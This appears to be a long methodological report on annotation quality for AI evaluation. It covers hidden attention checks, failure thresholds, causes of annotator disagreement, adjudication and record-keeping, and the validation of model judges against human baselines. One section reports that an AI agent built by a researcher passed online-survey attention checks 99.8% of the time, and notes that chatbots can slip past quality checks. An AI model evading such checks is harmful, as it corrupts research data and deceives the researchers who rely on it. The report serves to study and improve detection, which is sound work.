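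The six remaining annotators passed every check in the main round, about 33 each at the reported rate. Someone who answered both questions at random on a fifth of the items would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all. Yet kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. One annotator labelled 37% of the comments as anti-immigrant, and another 16%. The strictest annotator flagged 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition, compared with 18% to 33% for the others. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain such large differences.

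Trained staff can also pass most hidden checks and still have low agreement. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used an in-house team, removed people who repeatedly failed checks and had others redo their work. In the final dataset, annotators passed over 97% of the checks on average, partly because of these removals. Alpha averaged only 0.28 over six criteria, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. The researchers attribute the low alpha to lopsided ratings, but it is also much easier to notice that a response is gibberish than to tell a good response from a slightly better one.

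They tested that harder skill by comparing annotators' ratings of 210 responses with those of a more experienced team. A rating counted as accurate if it lay between that team's lowest and highest scores, and 91% did. For conciseness, accuracy was 95%, but the correlation between the two teams' average ratings was only 0.12. If nearly every response is concise, an annotator can be accurate by this standard without being able to identify the few that aren't.

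### When most people fail

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowd workers to mark factual errors in short hotel summaries written by a model. Each worker received eight ordinary summaries and two checks. One check paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with a summary that mentioned views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed.

Carelessness may not fully explain the failures. Many workers marked correct statements as errors, especially when the hotel description was long. Experts examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. In an earlier evaluation, annotators only had to choose a category for the whole summary, and about two-thirds passed a single check. The evaluations also used different numbers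 of checks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But when three-quarters of workers fail, a project should examine the task and the checks before it blames the workers.

After running three pilots and spending almost £800, Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowd workers aren't suited to tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments.

### How many failures are too many?

A rule of two failures and out becomes a problem if the project keeps counting for as long as someone works. Suppose an annotator guesses on 20% of items that have two possible labels. Half of the guesses are right by luck, so the annotator fails 10% of the checks. The chance of at least two failures in ten checks is:

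1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 = 0.26

Ten checks therefore miss this annotator 74% of the time. A careful annotator who slips on 1% of checks has the following chance of at least two failures in 200:

1 − 0.99^200 − 200 × 0.01 × 0.99^199 = 0.60

With one check per 20 items, a person reaches 200 checks after 4,000 items. The rule would remove most careful people who stay that long.

A better rule also takes the passes into account. The guesser is ten times as likely as the careful annotator to fail a check (10% against 1%) and slightly less likely to pass it (90% against 99%). After f failures and s passes, the evidence for guessing is:

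likelihood ratio = (0.10 / 0.01)^f × (0.90 / 0.99)^s

Two failures in ten checks give a likelihood ratio of about 47 in favour of guessing, but two failures in 200 checks favour care by more than a million to one. About 24 passes cancel out one failure, so the evidence points to guessing only when someone fails more than about 4% of checks.

A simple rule based on this rate is to review anyone who fails three or more checks in a block of 50.

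| Rule | Guesser caught | Careful annotator flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures in the first 10 checks | 26% | 0.4% |
| Two failures at any time in 200 checks | Over 99% | 60% |
| Three failures in one block of 50 | 89% | 1.4% |
| Three failures in any of four blocks of 50 | Over 99% | 5% |

Blocks delay detection, because 50 checks take 1,000 items at one check per 20. The project can add an early review for anyone who fails two of the first ten checks. This would have a 99% chance of catching someone who guesses on every item, and it would rarely affect careful people.

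### Familiar and translated checks

The calculation assumes that every check is new to the annotator. If a project has 40 checks and an annotator is checked 200 times, they see each one about five times. Annotators may then remember the answers or share them with colleagues, so the project needs a steady supply of new checks. These should also look like ordinary items, because someone who skims everything else can still pass an obvious check, such as a response with its words in reverse order.

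Translation can make a check harder, for example if the check depends on a drug name that people rarely use in the other language. Suppose careful annotators fail 1% of the English checks but 5% of the Nepali translations. Flagging anyone who fails at least three of 50 checks would then flag 1.4% of the careful English annotators and 46% of the careful Nepali ones. A fluent speaker should write or adapt the checks in each language, and the project should set a separate normal failure rate for each. If a whole group fails the same translated check, the translation is probably at fault.

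### Language models can pass the checks

Online surveys use similar checks, and language models can get past them. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys. It escaped detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. The agent passed checks that included instruction-following tasks, according to the abstract of Westwood's paper, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

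How often this happens is disputed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025. They estimated that the share who used a language model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They had no proof of who had used one and relied on signs such as pasted text.

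A later study found far less, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outside researchers can't test the tool. Xu and Malkin counted people who might only have polished an answer with a chatbot, while the Prolific study was designed to detect surveys completed by bots.

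The flagged responses were of poor quality, and the study's lead author attributes them to old-fashioned scripts. In the researchers' own tests, chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, so quality checks that catch these scripts may miss chatbots.

Neither study covers people who label AI outputs, but an annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot could pass easy checks in the same way. Two annotators who use the same chatbot would also tend to agree. The labels could still be poor, though. In the hotel study, OpenAI's o3-mini passed the checks that most workers failed, but marked far too few errors in the ordinary summaries.

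Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use. These checks work better when annotators write reasons for their labels, because a few clicks reveal little. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had, though AI use there was already low without the request. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

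### Disclosure, pay and appeal

Annotators should know before they start that some items are checks, what the software records and what happens if they fail a check. The project doesn't have to reveal which items are checks. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements, and they paid everyone regardless of suspected AI use. Paying everyone was reasonable because their methods couldn't prove that any particular person had used a chatbot.

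Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour regardless of quality and a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing the checks, which together matched the UK living wage at the time, £12.60. The pass rate was 24%, so about three-quarters of the workers earned less than the living wage. The long descriptions may have caused many of the failures. A project can avoid underpaying workers by paying the full rate for all time worked and using checks only to decide who continues.

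Even the rule based on blocks of 50 would flag about 54 of every 1,000 careful annotators over 200 checks. A person should therefore review each flag, show the annotator the failed checks and ask for an explanation. For example, a pharmacist may have rejected a dose because the official limit has changed since the answer key was written. In that case, the project should correct the check, reinstate anyone who lost work because of it and replace the checks that the annotator has now seen.

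## How should disagreements be settled and recorded?

When annotators label an item differently, the project team has to decide whether to give the item a single final label and, if so, who chooses it. The right procedure depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Five causes of disagreement

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) print an item from a public dataset in which a user asks how much shrimp someone with a shellfish allergy can eat. After a muddled answer, the user concludes that three shrimp must be fine. The next response calls this "probably not a good idea" but adds that serious consequences are very unlikely. That reassurance is dangerous because a small amount of shellfish can cause a life-threatening reaction. Annotators labelling this response as safe or harmful could disagree for any of the first three reasons in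 the table. The last two examples in the table come from other items.

| Cause | Example | What to do | Single final label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator means to choose "harmful" and clicks "safe" | Ask the annotator to correct it | Yes |
| Unclear guideline | The guidelines don't say whether a warning makes up for false reassurance | Write the missing rule and relabel the items it affects | Yes, under the new rule |
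| Missing information or expertise | An annotator doesn't know how little shellfish can cause a severe reaction | Provide a source or ask someone qualified | Yes |
| Ambiguous item | A user asks for the usual ibuprofen dose without saying whether it is for a child | Add the context or mark the item as ambiguous | Only if the context settles it |
| Difference of values | One psychiatrist wants a reminder that the response comes from an AI, and another is satisfied with a referral | Keep both views | Only as a stated policy |

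A developer may still need one rule for a question of values, for example so that its chatbot behaves consistently. The final label then records the developer's policy and doesn't show that either psychiatrist made a mistake.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the causes under the data, the task and the annotator. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) makes a similar division and concludes that a project should allow for unclear items and unclear labels, which both increase disagreement, before it judges an annotator by how often they disagree with others.

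Researchers have only a rough idea of how common each cause of disagreement is in AI feedback. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind two datasets of preference pairs. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories, and a pair could belong to more than one. The table shows six of the categories.

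| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the responses | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' preferences, not their mistakes. Differences of taste are common, but the study can't show how common annotators' mistakes are, because none of its ten categories covers them. The "errors" category refers only to errors in the responses. A difference in length also doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement, since one annotator may have noticed an error in the longer response. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, which suggests that annotators' mistakes may be frequent.

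The labelling form can also affect which items people disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students label 720 items both by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two responses. The strongly disputed items were mostly different in the two forms, with an overlap of 0.25 (1 would mean identical sets). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items. But the students didn't repeat either form, so ordinary inconsistency could explain part of the difference.

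Written reasons help separate slips from real disagreements. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and gave a reason for each label. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and reasons blind (*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, 2026), including their own (*Fine-Grained Perspectives*, 2026). If an annotator rejects their own label and reason, the label was probably a slip. If all four accept the reasons for two different labels, the item probably has two defensible answers.

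### When the only expert is outvoted

Suppose three annotators who passed the project's medical test label the shellfish response. Two call it safe because it advises against eating the shrimp, and they rate it 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. The third, an allergy nurse, calls it harmful and rates it 5.

| Method | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | How many people on the panel know about allergies |
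| Averaging | A mean of 3 or a median of 2 | The score at which the project removes a response |
| Discussion | Harmful, if the nurse persuades the others | The strength of her argument and her status in the group |
| Senior adjudicator | Harmful, if the adjudicator knows about allergies | The adjudicator's expertise |

Majority voting works badly when an item is so complex that most people get it wrong and experts are a minority, as Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Suppose the nurse is right on 95% of allergy items, the other two are each right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The nurse is right and both others are wrong on 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 15.2% of items. She is wrong and both others are right on 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8%. When the other two outvote her, she is right 89% of the time. If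 they are each right on 80% of items, this falls to 54%, so an expert's vote shouldn't automatically win.

Averaging gives the nurse some influence. The median is less sensitive to her vote than the mean, and would still be 2 if she had given the response a 3. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* describes a project that used medians for eye photographs. Two ophthalmologists graded each photograph independently, and a third joined them if they disagreed on whether a disease was present. Taking the median works well for random errors on a graded scale, but not when one grader has seen something that the others missed.

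Discussion gives a lone expert a chance to explain. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers exchanged arguments over several turns, and individual accuracy on a word-association task rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. People can probably recognise a good answer to a word puzzle once someone has explained it. The other annotators can likewise check the nurse's claim in a medical source. They can't look up whether a response is too cold, so the most persistent person may win that argument.

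Discussing one item can also settle similar ones. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people discussed a disputed item and then wrote a guideline for similar cases. For the shellfish response, the guideline might be that a warning doesn't make up for false reassurance about a severe reaction.

Having a senior adjudicator settle disagreements is quicker than discussing them. In a study of diabetic eye disease in Egypt, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. If they didn't all agree, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided. Seniority and expertise usually go together in an eye clinic, but they may not in an annotation project. The senior person may be a linguist who knows less about allergies than a nurse on the team, and could side with the two annotators who outvoted her even when she is right.

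Status and earlier votes can influence both discussions and adjudicators. An adjudicator who knows the vote was two to one may lean towards the majority when unsure, and the decision will then look like independent support for it. To reduce this risk, the adjudicator can label the item before seeing any votes, then read the annotators' reasons without their names and make the final decision. The record should include both the first label and the final one.

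### Evidence from eye photographs and chest X-rays

The most detailed measurements of how adjudication changes labels come from medical imaging. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. The specialists first graded alone on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

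The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 photographs, about 6%. It was more severe on 97 of them and less severe on 16. The panel finally graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse, and the majority vote had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%. The majority had graded 22 of those 25 as showing no disease.

A majority vote can miss a faint sign that only one of three people notices. Krause and colleagues compared the panel's consensus with the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and found 193 differences. A retina specialist attributed 69 of them to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and 39 to artifacts such as dust on the lens. Another 30 concerned whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed. Many of the disagreements therefore had a specific cause that people could look for in the photograph.

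However, the specialists who voted also set the final grade, and no independent test showed which grade was right. The 11.9% measures how often discussion moved the panel's verdict to moderate or worse. It isn't an error rate for majority voting, since the specialists could also have persuaded each other to see disease that wasn't there.

In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested whether a second panel would reach the same answers as the first. Two panels of three radiologists each read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing online, in a random order each round. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the two panels under three ways of combining the readings, and between single readers for comparison.

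| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if anyone flags it | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy areas in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion improved agreement between the panels most for fractures and fluid in the lungs. For the other findings, it did about as well as a majority vote. Radiologists who had missed a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so recording a fracture whenever any reader flagged one worked as well as discussion. Fluid was harder because readers disagreed about how much was significant.

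Once someone has found a wrong dose in a chatbot's response, others can confirm it, as with a fracture. A first pass over high-risk items may therefore flag a response if any annotator does. Someone still has to check the flagged responses, because this rule produces more false alarms. If three annotators each wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, independently of each other, it flags 14% of safe responses, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote.

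The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. In one case, a lone dissenter measured the heart on the X-ray and convinced the other two. In another, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and came to opposite conclusions. The consensus can therefore depend on who is on the panel, even when everyone is qualified.

### Which items should go to an adjudicator?

Some recent papers on AI evaluation use adjudication to check the labels in existing benchmarks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined items on which either of two model judges, JEV and GPT-6, disagreed with the benchmark's label. A human annotator and a language model labelled each item, and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements. People could mark an item "indecisive", and it then counted for neither judge.

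The human annotator and the language model agreed on 58.0% of the items from one benchmark and 83.5% from another. The adjudicator never saw these items, so any mistake the annotator and the model shared stayed in the final labels. The paper also warns that the language model may have the same weaknesses as the judges it helps evaluate.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) rechecked labels marking whether a summary contains invented claims. When two models both contradicted the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The models' accuracy rose once the new labels replaced the old ones. This is good evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong, but weak evidence that the benchmarks underestimate the models, because the adjudicators checked only those labels.

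Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and 100 of its labels are wrong. A model gives the correct answer on 810 of the 900 correctly labelled items and on 50 of the other 100, so its real accuracy is 86%. Its measured accuracy is also 86%, because its 50 wrong answers on the mislabelled items match the labels. If adjudicators correct wrong labels only where the model disagrees with them, its measured accuracy rises to 91%, because those 50 wrong answers are still counted as correct.

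A project can avoid this by also sending some undisputed items to the adjudicator. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) did so for macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Specialists graded every image on which the human graders and the algorithm disagreed, plus a random 5% of the rest. In the benchmark example, 5% of the 860 undisputed items would be 43 items, with only two or three wrong labels among them. A small project therefore needs to send a larger share.

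### A complete record

A final label doesn't show how the project reached it. The table shows an invented record for the shellfish response. The annotators' codes are pseudonyms, and the project keeps the list linking them to names in a separate file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | M-0412, version 1 |
| Guidelines | Version 3.1 |
| Slice | English, medical, high risk |
| Original vote 1 | A07, physiotherapist, 4 March, 10:12. Safe, confidence 3 of 5. "It advises against eating the shrimp." |
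| Original vote 2 | A15, pharmacist, 4 March, 15:30. Safe, confidence 2 of 5. "Cautious enough, though vague." |
| Original vote 3 | A22, allergy nurse, 5 March, 09:40. Harmful, confidence 5 of 5. "It plays down the risk. A small amount can cause a severe reaction." |
| Cause of the disagreement | Missing expertise and an unclear guideline |
| Adjudicator | J03, allergist, 9 March. Chose "harmful" before seeing the votes |
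| Final label | Harmful |
| Reason | The user could eat the shrimp because of the false reassurance, and the warning doesn't correct it |
| Guideline change | Version 3.2: a warning doesn't make up for false reassurance about a severe reaction |

The "final label" field also needs an "unresolved" option, so that an adjudicator doesn't have to invent an answer to an ambiguous item. If an annotator corrects a slip, the software should add the correction as a new entry and keep the original vote.

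Recording votes under pseudonyms is more useful than recording them unlinked because it shows each person's habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that one of the four VariErr annotators chose "neutral" most often and another gave the most "contradiction" labels. Basile and colleagues also recommend collecting confidence scores because they help to identify difficult items and allow other ways of combining the votes. In the example, both annotators who chose "safe" were unsure, which the two-to-one vote alone would not show.

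### What the record makes possible later

Anyone who has the original votes can calculate agreement before adjudication. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged 299 items in a study of sycophancy, discussed the conflicting cases and kept their own labels if they still disagreed. Pairs of annotators then agreed on 91% to 97% of the items, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.94. The paper states that these figures don't measure independent reliability. With labels from before the discussion, it could have reported independent reliability too, much as the Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study reported its disagreements from before adjudication.

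Teams can also recombine the votes under a different rule. A team that builds a safety filter might label a response harmful if any annotator flagged it, which would change the label of the shellfish response without new annotation. Another team might give more weight to annotators who have done well on similar items.

Records also let a project audit its adjudicators. Suppose two adjudicators each decide 100 randomly assigned two-to-one splits, and one sides with the majority 95 times and the other 70 times. The margin of error on this 25-point difference is about 10 points, so they almost certainly work differently. To find out which is right, the project could have both decide the same items without seeing each other's answers, and check the items that have a factual answer against a source. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, two adjudicators chose different labels for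 17 of 100 disputed items from one dataset.

When a guideline changes, the project can use the version number to find items labelled under the old rule, and the written reasons to help identify which of those the change affects. After version 3.2 takes effect, for example, it could search for "safe" votes whose reasons mention a warning. Krause and colleagues had to make a similar correction. Some of their specialists had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as a sign of macular edema, but the study's protocol set the limit at one. The panel reassessed every image that might show edema.

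### The case for releasing individual votes

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail at which a project can publish its labels:

1. one final label per item
2. the share of annotators who chose each label
3. each annotator's votes, without names
4. each annotator's votes together with information about their background

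The second level shows which items are disputed but not whether the same people always disagree. If three of ten annotators call each of 100 responses harmful, they could be the same three people every time or a different three for each response. Publishing only the mean hides even more, because scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 3 and 5. HelpSteer2 originally contained only mean scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), but now includes the individual annotations. The paper recommends the same for other preference datasets.

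Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority label on eight tasks. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators agreed very little with the majority. Average kappa with the majority was slightly higher for White annotators (0.42) than for Black annotators (0.37).

These results show that a majority label can represent many annotators poorly, but they don't explain why. Some of those annotators may have been careless. Disgust is also likely to be a rare label, which lowers kappa even for careful annotators. The gap between Black and White annotators is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). Other researchers could examine these explanations only if they had the individual votes.

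Basile and colleagues call for "data perspectivism", an approach that preserves annotators' different perspectives. In the weak form, a project collects many opinions and then reduces them to one label. In the strong form, the project keeps all the labels while training and testing a model. Basile and colleagues apply the idea to medicine as well as to matters of taste, and cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides.

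The strong form is most convincing for differences of values. Low agreement about a tumour shows that grading it is difficult, but doesn't make every grade equally correct. Similarly, two out of three votes for "safe" don't make the shellfish response two-thirds safe. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem. Written reasons and adjudication can help with this, so a project can keep the votes and still correct mistakes.

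### Cost, a single answer and privacy

Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for a task with two labels so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12 votes, a 10–2 split would be significant at the 5% level, but a 9–3 split wouldn't. With three votes, even a unanimous result would occur 25% of the time if everyone chose at random. Most projects can't afford 12 votes per item, but those that already collect two or three can store the individual votes at almost no extra cost.

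Adjudication takes more time, so a project should concentrate it where a wrong label matters most. The 2018 retinopathy study left differences between no disease and mild disease unresolved so that specialists could focus on more serious cases. An annotation project could likewise ignore splits between "good" and "very good" and adjudicate every split over "harmful". Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 images, equal in number to about 0.22% of their training images, and used them to choose their model's settings. They credit this small set with much better performance, although they also changed the model and enlarged its training data.

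Many users need a single label per item, because standard training methods and accuracy scores require one. A project can publish a default label along with the votes and the rule used to combine them. Users can't recover the votes from a majority label alone. The default should have a version number, since two papers that combine the same votes differently can report different results for the same model.

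Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues prefer anonymous votes and recommend publishing annotators' backgrounds only where a project can do so responsibly. This condition is necessary for data like their sentiment dataset, where only two annotators were Middle Eastern and only one was non-binary. Anyone who knew that the non-binary person had taken part could pick out all of that person's votes, even under a pseudonym.

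The public version of a record should therefore contain less than the internal one. For the shellfish response, the project could change "allergy nurse" to "medical annotator", leave out the times and replace the written reasons with broad categories. It should ask annotators for consent before they start, use new pseudonyms for each dataset and merge very small groups. If only two people label a slice, as in the Nepali medical example, these steps may not be enough to protect them. The project can then keep the individual votes internal, or show them only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

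## How do slice figures change the use of labels to train and test models?

Developers often let a model judge grade outputs because people are slow and expensive, and they justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with people. That figure means little without a human baseline, which is how often people agree with each other on the same task. A judge that agrees with people 75% of the time does about as well as another person if people agree with each other 75% of the time, but badly if they agree 95% of the time. The baseline has to come from the same slice as the judge's figure because both can vary by slice.

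### One judge, four languages

*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested systems that interpret between two people who don't share a language, using 5,624 scenarios built from film and television subtitles. For each scenario, a model wrote about 16 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a Korean translation uses the polite level of speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each translation met the criteria. To check its judgments, 11 native speakers of the target languages applied the same criteria to a sample of translations before seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini's answers matched theirs in 75.4% of 3,485 cases.

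| Target language | Judge with people | People with each other | Fleiss' kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.5% | None published | None published |
| Bengali | 72.5% | 68.6% | 0.125 |
| Indonesian | 69.6% | 70.0% | 0.093 |
| Korean | 75.7% | 77.2% | 0.280 |

In Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, the judge matches a person about as often as another person does. The judge's match rate is highest in Arabic, but without a rate between two people for comparison, this could mean that the judge is good or that the items are easy.

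Matching a low human baseline is only weak evidence that a judge is reliable, though. People answered "yes" about 80% of the time in the three languages with a baseline, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 68% of items. The Indonesian speakers agreed on 70%. A judge that always answered "yes" would match about 80% of people's answers, more than either Gemini or a second native speaker did in any of the three languages. A project should therefore also compare the judge with people on chance-corrected agreement and on the label that matters most, which here is "no".

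The baseline is low partly because the annotators never saw the original message, since Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find people fluent in both languages of each pair. The annotators rated 18% to 43% of the kinds of criterion as requiring that message. When the judge's answer is "no" and a person's is "yes", the judge's answer may reflect information that the person couldn't see.

The disagreements also ran mostly in one direction. Haznitrama and Oh calculated how often people accepted the judge's "yes" and "no" verdicts for each kind of criterion, and used these rates to adjust its scores for the whole benchmark. The pass rate rose from 61.2% to 80.0% for translations into Korean and from 69.6% to 81.4% for Bengali, but only from 54.5% to 56.2% for Arabic. Korean is 8 points behind Bengali and 7 ahead of Arabic on the judge's scores, but 1 point behind Bengali and 24 ahead of Arabic after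 the adjustment. A developer deciding which language to improve first would therefore see very different gaps between languages, although the adjusted scores still reflect anything the annotators missed.

### A fair comparison with physicians

The human baseline also has to be measured against the same kind of reference as the judge. Suppose a judge and every annotator each choose the right one of two labels 85% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators agree on 75% of items. The judge matches the majority of three annotators on 81%, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. An annotator matches a majority that includes their own vote on 87%. The judge and the annotators are equally good, but the judge looks better if a paper compares its 81% with the 75%, and worse if the paper compares it with the 87%.

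*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. Three senior physicians judged whether a model's interpretations of Chinese laboratory reports met 1,296 criteria. The researchers tested their automated grader against the majority of the three. They tested each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. Both references amount to a majority of three, so they are of similar quality, and no physician was tested against a reference that included their own vote.

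They measured agreement with macro F1. For each label, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 for one label equals positive agreement on that label. In the earlier slice of 100 general questions, F1 is 0.40 for "harmful" and 0.97 for "safe", so macro F1 is 0.68 even though the annotators agreed on 94% of the items.

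Medical benchmarks adopted macro F1 after HealthBench (2025), which scores health conversations against rubrics written by physicians and sorts the conversations into seven themes. A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), uses real chats with clinicians. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adopted macro F1 to compare its grader with physicians and adapted five of HealthBench's seven themes, including emergency referrals.

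Across all criteria, Zhao and colleagues' grader scored 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904. The table breaks these scores down by the part of the task each criterion tests.

| What the criterion tests | Judgements | Grader, macro F1 | Physicians, mean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant findings | 174 | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculation | 120 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 318 | 0.902 | 0.871 |
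| Applying the evidence | 153 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Critical errors | 297 | 0.906 | 0.930 |

The grader falls below the physicians only on critical errors, the most dangerous kind, and this gap is based on very few cases. The published F1 and accuracy imply that the grader matched its reference on 14 critical errors and differed from it on 6 judgements. For the best of the three physicians, the counts were 16 and 2. A developer who wanted to rely on the grader for safety would need many more responses that contain critical errors.

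Zhao and colleagues planned to accept the grader if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% interval included their mean. The second condition is easier to meet on a smaller slice, because the interval widens. The grader's interval for critical errors runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so it would pass, but so would a considerably worse grader. It is safer to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and check whether the interval rules out anything worse.

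Other validation samples are too small to divide by slice. In LiveMedBench, two physicians checked 50 cases with 292 criteria in total. Nearly half of the benchmark's cases belong to one theme, so the other four, which include emergency referrals, would average about 38 criteria each. At 85% agreement, the margin of error on 38 criteria is at least 11 points. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one of its judges on 82,500 decisions, but these came from 250 cases, each with 30 criteria and answers from 11 models. That is an average of about 31 cases for each of the benchmark's eight groups of specialties.

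### The noise ceiling

When people rate outputs on a scale, developers usually check a model's scores by correlating them with the mean human rating. Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because the mean rating contains error. Suppose each observed mean is the item's true score plus an unrelated error. The covariance of the true scores with the observed means is then just the variance of the true scores, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the noise ceiling:

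highest possible correlation = √(variance of true scores / variance of observed means) = √reliability

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, calculated this ceiling for ratings of how safe a street looks. In 70 sessions, people gave 3,669 ratings to 494 street photographs on a 1-to-5 scale. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, and the reliability of a single rating was about 0.14. The best correlation any model could reach would be 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

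The study's own average of 7.4 ratings gives a ceiling of 0.74. The model that Parkinson and colleagues tested reached 0.26, and a second version, 44% better on a benchmark of 49 images, reached 0.25. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a shared outside constraint limited both versions. That constraint can't have been noise in the ratings alone, because both versions scored far below the ceiling.

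Some researchers set the ceiling too low by not taking the square root of the reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) treats the ICC of the mean rating as the bound, and *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) uses the correlation between two halves of the panel. For ratings of arousal (how stirring an image is), that correlation was 0.69 in one dataset. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full panel's reliability is then 0.82, and its square root, the ceiling, is about 0.90. A ceiling that is too low makes a model seem closer to the limit than it is, so *Visual Affect Analysis* is too generous when it claims that the best model reached at least 98% of the ceiling for joy and sadness. Correcting the ceiling strengthens its finding of a real shortfall on arousal.

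If the model's own scores also vary from run to run, the ceiling drops further, to √(human reliability × model reliability) (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026). Reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, for example, give a ceiling of 0.72. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling for data in which some items get noisier ratings than others, so that developers can tell a weak model from unreliable labels. In *SCRIBE* (2026), estimating the ceiling from an ICC and by splitting the panel in half gave results within 0.005 of each other, so the choice between the methods may matter little.

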